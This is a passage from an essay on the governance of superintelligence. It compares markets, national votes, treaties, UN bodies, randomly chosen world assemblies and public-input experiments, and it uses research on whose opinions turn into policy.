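AI companies face the same kind of competitive pressure as the parents in Gyngell and Douglas's examples. In both industries, customers can get whatever the least cautious seller will offer. Governments have restrained gene editing, which shows that they can hold back a technology without first agreeing on an ideal future. But they acted before anyone was making money from edited babies, whereas AI already has more than a billion users and some of the world's largest companies backing it.

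Parents also have an authority that AI developers lack. A child can't make her own decisions, so nearly every society gives that job first to her parents. They usually love her and have to live with the results, and a court can overrule them if they neglect her. People can reasonably ask whether this authority extends to choosing her genes. AI developers have no such relation to the people their machines will affect, most of whom are adults who can speak for themselves. A company might compare itself to the parent of its own model, but a parent's authority over a child doesn't extend to the other people the child affects.

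Embryo selection would also take effect more slowly than superintelligence. If every family in the world began selecting embryos in 2027, their children would not make up half of the workforce until about 2070, so voters would have decades to notice what was happening and change the law. A company that finishes training a superintelligence could run thousands of copies of it the same day.

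## Whether democratic decisions would represent the world better

Having decades to change the law helps voters only if governments do what voters want. In 2014 the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published evidence that the American government mostly doesn't, unless richer people want the same thing.

### Whose opinions become law

Gilens collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a change in federal policy. For each change, he estimated support among people at the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income. He also recorded which of 43 powerful interest groups supported or opposed each change, and whether the government made it within four years.

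Gilens and Page then estimated how much each group's views mattered if the other groups' views stayed the same. A policy change that a fifth of affluent Americans supported had about an 18% chance of happening, and one that four-fifths supported had a 45% chance. Interest groups made a similar difference. But the chance stayed near 30% whether almost none or almost all middle-income Americans supported the change.

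Gilens and Page pointed out that ordinary people often got what they wanted, because affluent people often wanted it too, although one headline about their study read "Rich people rule!" They also found that Congress was slow to do what almost any group wanted. When 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened only 43% of the time.

### How often the rich and the middle disagree

In *When do the Rich Win?*, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien examined the same 1,779 policies and found that most rich people and most middle-income people agreed on 90% of them. On the other 185, the rich won 98 times and the middle won 87, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The rich did somewhat better at getting new laws. Changes that the rich wanted and the middle opposed happened 37% of the time, compared with 26% for changes that the middle wanted and the rich opposed.

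Poor people did worse. Of the 70 changes that only the poor favoured, 13 (19%) happened, compared with 24% of the changes that no income group favoured, although the numbers are too small to conclude much from the difference.

If a couple always order the same dish, a waiter's records won't show which of them chooses. Researchers have the same difficulty here, because the opinions of the rich and the middle are so alike. In earlier work, Gilens tried to get round it by looking only at policies on which two groups' support differed by more than 10 percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, argues that this can hide the influence of the poor, as in this invented example:

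| | Support among the poor | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Policies the rich like more | 20% | 34% |
| Policies the rich like more | 40% | 42% |
| Policies the poor like more | 60% | 30% |
| Policies the poor like more | 80% | 38% |

Within each kind of policy, the chance of passing rises by 8 points when support among the poor rises by 20 points. But the best-fitting straight line through all four rows is flat, so the poor appear to have no influence, an example of *Simpson's paradox*. Enns shows that the same method would imply that the American government ignored Democrats for two decades, which is hard to believe.

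Gilens and Page used a different method in 2014, but Enns finds that their result depends heavily on an assumption about errors in the surveys. When he simulated a government that followed only the rich, the poor still appeared to have influence, because rich and poor people had such similar opinions. He therefore thinks the data can show only that policy follows the public as a whole at least as closely as it follows business groups, not that the government listens to everyone equally.

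The statistician Andrew Gelman (2026), in *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated”*, asked Enns whether this changed the political conclusion. In the data, as in the example, policies the rich like more still pass more often. Enns replied that these policies include some that most rich people disliked, so it is an odd sort of advantage.

They agreed that the surveys provide no evidence about the very rich. An American family at the 90th percentile had an income of about $155,000 in 2022, which Enns compares to the combined income of two schoolteachers in Bakersfield, California. This is a serious gap for questions about AI, because the people who fund AI companies and political campaigns are far richer than that.

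European governments also seem to favour the better-off slightly. Persson and Sundell (2023), in *The Rich Have a Slight Edge*, studied about 3,000 policy proposals in 30 countries. On average, policy five years later matched the wishes of 53.7% of people in the poorest fifth, 55.1% in the middle fifth and 57.1% in the richest fifth. They found no sign that inequality, campaign finance rules, trade union membership or voter turnout explained the gap. When they instead counted how often policy matched the majority view in each group, the middle group did best.

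The gap may also depend on how long a period researchers study. WealthPol's *What Do We Know About the Link Between Affluence and Political Responsiveness?* describes research in which short-term changes in redistribution followed the preferences of the affluent, while the long-run level of redistribution followed the interests of the middle class.

Markets treat the same people less equally than voting does. Enns's two teachers earn about twice the median American household income, so as customers they have about twice the influence of a median household. As voters, people like them got their way in 53% of their disagreements with middle-income people. So within a rich democracy, voting probably represents middle-income people better than buying does. The evidence that voting represents the poor better is less encouraging.

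### Four per cent of humanity

These studies all examine whether governments respond to their own citizens. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so even a fair American vote on superintelligence would leave out nearly everyone affected. About 155 million people voted in the 2024 presidential election, and a bare majority of them would be less than 1% of humanity.

A market leaves out fewer foreigners than an American election does. Americans do roughly 30% of the world's household spending, so people elsewhere do about 70%. The average American therefore has about ten times as much influence as the average foreigner:

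(30 ÷ 4) ÷ (70 ÷ 96) ≈ 10

That is very unequal, but a foreigner's influence on an American election is officially zero.

People outside the United States can also vote for governments that regulate American companies. In 2024 the European Parliament passed the AI Act by 523 votes to 46, and American companies have to follow it to sell to the European Union's 450 million people. Malawi's parliament could pass an identical law, but a company might stop selling there. So a country's political influence over AI depends partly on how much its people can spend.

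### Treaties and the United Nations

The most familiar way to include other countries is a treaty. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which every country eventually joined, governments phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. This was easier because few companies made the chemicals and they could develop substitutes. A treaty on superintelligence would need at least the United States and China, where companies develop most AI systems.

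Treaties bind only the countries that join, and a small minority can keep a country out. The United States Senate ratifies a treaty by a two-thirds vote, so 34 senators can block it. In theory, they could all come from the 17 smallest states, which have about 7% of the American population and 0.3% of the world's.

The United Nations includes nearly every country, but it doesn't represent people equally. In the General Assembly, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, has the same single vote as India, with more than 1.4 billion. Many delegates represent governments that their citizens didn't freely elect. The Assembly generally can't pass binding laws. The Security Council can issue binding orders, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto them.

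The UN has so far organised advice and discussion on AI. Over American objections, the General Assembly appointed a scientific panel of 40 experts, which first met in March 2026. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July, a few days before governments gathered in Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Its first full assessment is due in 2027, according to Capital FM's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Understanding and Regulation*. By November, new co-chairs were planning a second dialogue, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026). Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* notes that the panel's role is scientific and that it has no power to regulate.

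The UN scientific panel did describe the problem of borders. WAM's *AI moving faster than governments can keep up* (2026) reports the panel's finding that many developing countries depend on AI they cannot build, inspect or adapt. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) reports the panel's warning that governments may be too late to act on a danger by the time scientists have clear evidence of it.

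In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, McNeil (2026) objects that spreading AI quickly to poorer countries, as the UN wants to do, would make them more dependent on the same few companies. He adds that UN officials have treated the spread of AI as inevitable and discussed only how to manage it. If he is right, poorer countries have gained a place in the discussion but no chance to ask whether anyone should build the most dangerous systems. Even so, a cheap chatbot that gives good medical advice may be worth some dependence.

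### A world assembly chosen by lot

A third option is to choose ordinary people at random from the whole world. Organisers tried this for climate change in 2021. They picked 100 points on a map at random, favouring places with more people, and local groups recruited candidates near each point. A second draw then chose one candidate per point. The members met online for several weeks and sent the UN climate summit in Glasgow a declaration that no government had to follow.

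A similar assembly on superintelligence with 1,000 members would have about 40 Americans and 180 Indians. A larger assembly is more likely to reflect the majority view. If 55% of humanity favoured a ban, a majority of a random assembly would favour it about 82% of the time with 100 members and about 99.9% of the time with 1,000. The purpose of meeting is to let members reconsider their views after hearing the arguments, so some might change their minds.

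The calculation assumes that the people chosen agree to come and can speak freely. A member from a dictatorship might fear being punished at home for their vote. Whoever wrote the briefing papers could also influence the result. The other eight billion people would not have chosen their representatives, although each would have had the same chance of becoming one.

*Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (Konya, Turan and colleagues, 2023) makes a more ambitious proposal, that systems affecting everyone should follow the "will of humanity". It represents this will as a huge table with a row for each person's considered preferences about possible futures. The paper leaves open how to combine the rows into one decision. That is the hardest part, because a market and an election could start from the same table and reach opposite results by weighting the rows differently.

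### How much power the public has received

AI companies and governments have run several smaller experiments in asking the public. Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a way to compare them. Their Democracy Levels run from L0 to L5, according to how much power a company or government hands over:

| Level | What happens to the public's decision |
|---|---|
| L0 | There isn't one, because the authority decides alone |
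| L1 | The authority considers it as advice |
| L2 | It takes effect unless the authority vetoes it under rules set beforehand |
| L3 | It is binding |
| L4 | It is binding, and certain events automatically trigger the process |
| L5 | The public also controls when and how such decisions take place |

The best-known experiment is Collective Constitutional AI. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked a roughly representative group of about 1,000 Americans to suggest and vote on principles for a chatbot. The participants wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers kept statements supported by people who otherwise tended to disagree, and Anthropic used them to train a small research model.

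About half of the ideas in the public's principles matched those in Anthropic's own, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on making AI accessible to disabled people. The public can write workable principles, since the model trained on theirs showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's and was about as good at language and mathematics.

But Anthropic chose the question, edited the answers and decided what to do with them. Ovadya and colleagues rate the exercise L1, and report that Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released. The exercise could have been L2 if Anthropic had said in advance how it would decide whether to accept what the public wrote.

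Meta's Community Forums were also L1, and Meta remained free to ignore participants' views. In a 2023 forum run with Stanford University, 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed chatbots in small groups and questioned experts. Most supported letting chatbots use past conversations to improve their answers, as long as users knew about it.

In each round of the Collective Intelligence Project's Global Dialogues, about 1,000 people from dozens of countries answer questions online and vote on one another's answers. In 2025, participants tended to trust their chatbots more than the companies that made them. The dialogues reach people in poorer countries whom Collective Constitutional AI left out, but not the more than two billion people who don't use the internet. The dialogues can be L1 at most, and only if a company or government takes the results into account.

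Citizens' assemblies on AI have had no more power. In early 2024 Belgium brought together 60 randomly chosen residents for three weekends to advise politicians. A few months earlier, during Britain's AI Safety Summit, a panel of 11 members of the English public attended talks by experts and wrote recommendations. These included a global body to govern AI, with citizens sitting alongside governments, academics and industry. Nobody had promised to act on the recommendations, and no such body exists.

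Meta's Oversight Board, which rules on whether the company was right to remove particular posts, has much more power than the groups that resembled the public, which could only advise. Ovadya and colleagues rate the board's rulings L4, because they are binding and Meta doesn't choose when to ask for them. But the board consists of experts and public figures, and it was not designed to represent Meta's users.

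Ovadya and colleagues don't recommend the highest level for everything, since a binding decision by badly informed people could do harm. They think the case for handing over power is strongest when a decision has large effects on outsiders who cannot opt out. The decision to build superintelligence fits that description well, but none of these experiments let the public decide whether a company should build it.

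### What American voters did about AI

American voters have more power than any of these panels. In the November 2026 midterm elections, candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* by the law firm WilmerHale. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027.

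The AI industry had tried to influence the result. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict regulation, raised $125 million in 2025 from backers including Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour safeguards. The newsletter Transformer, in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), judged that the industry's groups did poorly, that the pro-safety groups did well, and that AI as an issue decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

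The result is therefore weak evidence of what Americans want done about superintelligence. Someone who voted for a Democrat because of grocery prices also voted, perhaps without realising it, for that candidate's views on AI. Buchanan's comparison of voting and buying applies here, since a voter has to accept all of a candidate's positions together.

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits. It would also pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The libertarian magazine Reason objected in November that the ban would criminalise AI that people already use. Casar has since said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, is a priority for the next Congress.

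Neither ban has become law, and President Trump could veto one. But elected legislators have at least proposed a decision that customers can't make by choosing between chatbots. If Congress passed a ban, Americans could vote out the legislators responsible, but people in Manila would again have to live with the result.

### Ignorance, lobbying and a single winner

Voters know little about most policies, and few could explain how an AI company tests a new model. Ignorance alone is less harmful than it sounds, because random mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose a million people vote on a safety rule. The 100,000 who understand it favour it by 60% to 40%, a lead of 20,000 votes. If the other 900,000 vote at random, they will split almost evenly and the rule will almost certainly pass.

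But if the uninformed voters share a mistake and oppose the rule by just 52% to 48%, their majority of 36,000 against it will outweigh the informed voters' majority of 20,000 for it. A frightening film or a misleading advertisement could shift opinion that much. A citizens' assembly should help by giving its members time to study the question, but it helps less where experts disagree, as they do about how dangerous superintelligence would be.

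Lobbying is a different problem, because lobbyists understand the policy very well. In Gilens and Page's study, business groups together had nearly twice as much influence as mass-membership groups such as trade unions. A single business group was no more influential than a single mass-membership group, but about twice as many business groups took part in the average dispute. This is one way the market's unequal weights carry over into politics.

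The industry's poor results in 2026 suggest that money has limited power when voters pay attention. But officials make many important decisions about AI between elections, in export rules and government contracts that few voters follow.

Democratic control could also leave a single government in charge of superintelligence. Selectorate theory predicts that even democratic leaders would use it mainly to benefit the voters who keep them in office. The United States briefly had a similar monopoly on nuclear weapons. In 1946 it offered to put atomic energy under an international authority and give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, so the talks failed, and the Soviets tested their own bomb in 1949.

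That ended the American monopoly, but the builder of the first superintelligence might be able to stop anyone else from catching up. If the American government built it, American voters could still remove their president, at least if elections continued, but everyone else would depend on American goodwill. A company in sole control would be no better for foreigners, and Americans could not vote it out.

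### Who is left out, and by how much

The options differ greatly in how much they count Americans and everyone else:

| Way of deciding | Americans' share of the influence | How much an average American counts |
|---|---|---|
| Household spending worldwide | About 30% | 10 times as much as a foreigner |
| A vote in the United States | 100% | Foreigners don't count |
| A vote in the UN General Assembly | 0.5% | An eighth as much as a foreigner |
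| A world assembly chosen by lot | About 4% | The same as a foreigner |

The first row overstates how well the market represents people, because it averages rich and poor foreigners together and leaves out the extra influence of investors. The figures for the General Assembly assume that every government represents its people, but many do not. People not yet born have no influence in any row.

For embryo selection, it is a fairly small problem that a national vote excludes people in other countries. If American parents select their embryos, most of the people affected for the first few decades will live in the United States, and other countries can make their own rules. An American vote would leave out the children, but it would give poor families a much more equal say than a market in which selection costs tens of thousands of dollars.

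Superintelligence would affect people outside the country that builds it. An American vote on it would treat Americans more equally than a market does, but would exclude the other 96% of humanity. A world assembly would exclude the fewest living people, but no company or government has agreed to obey one.
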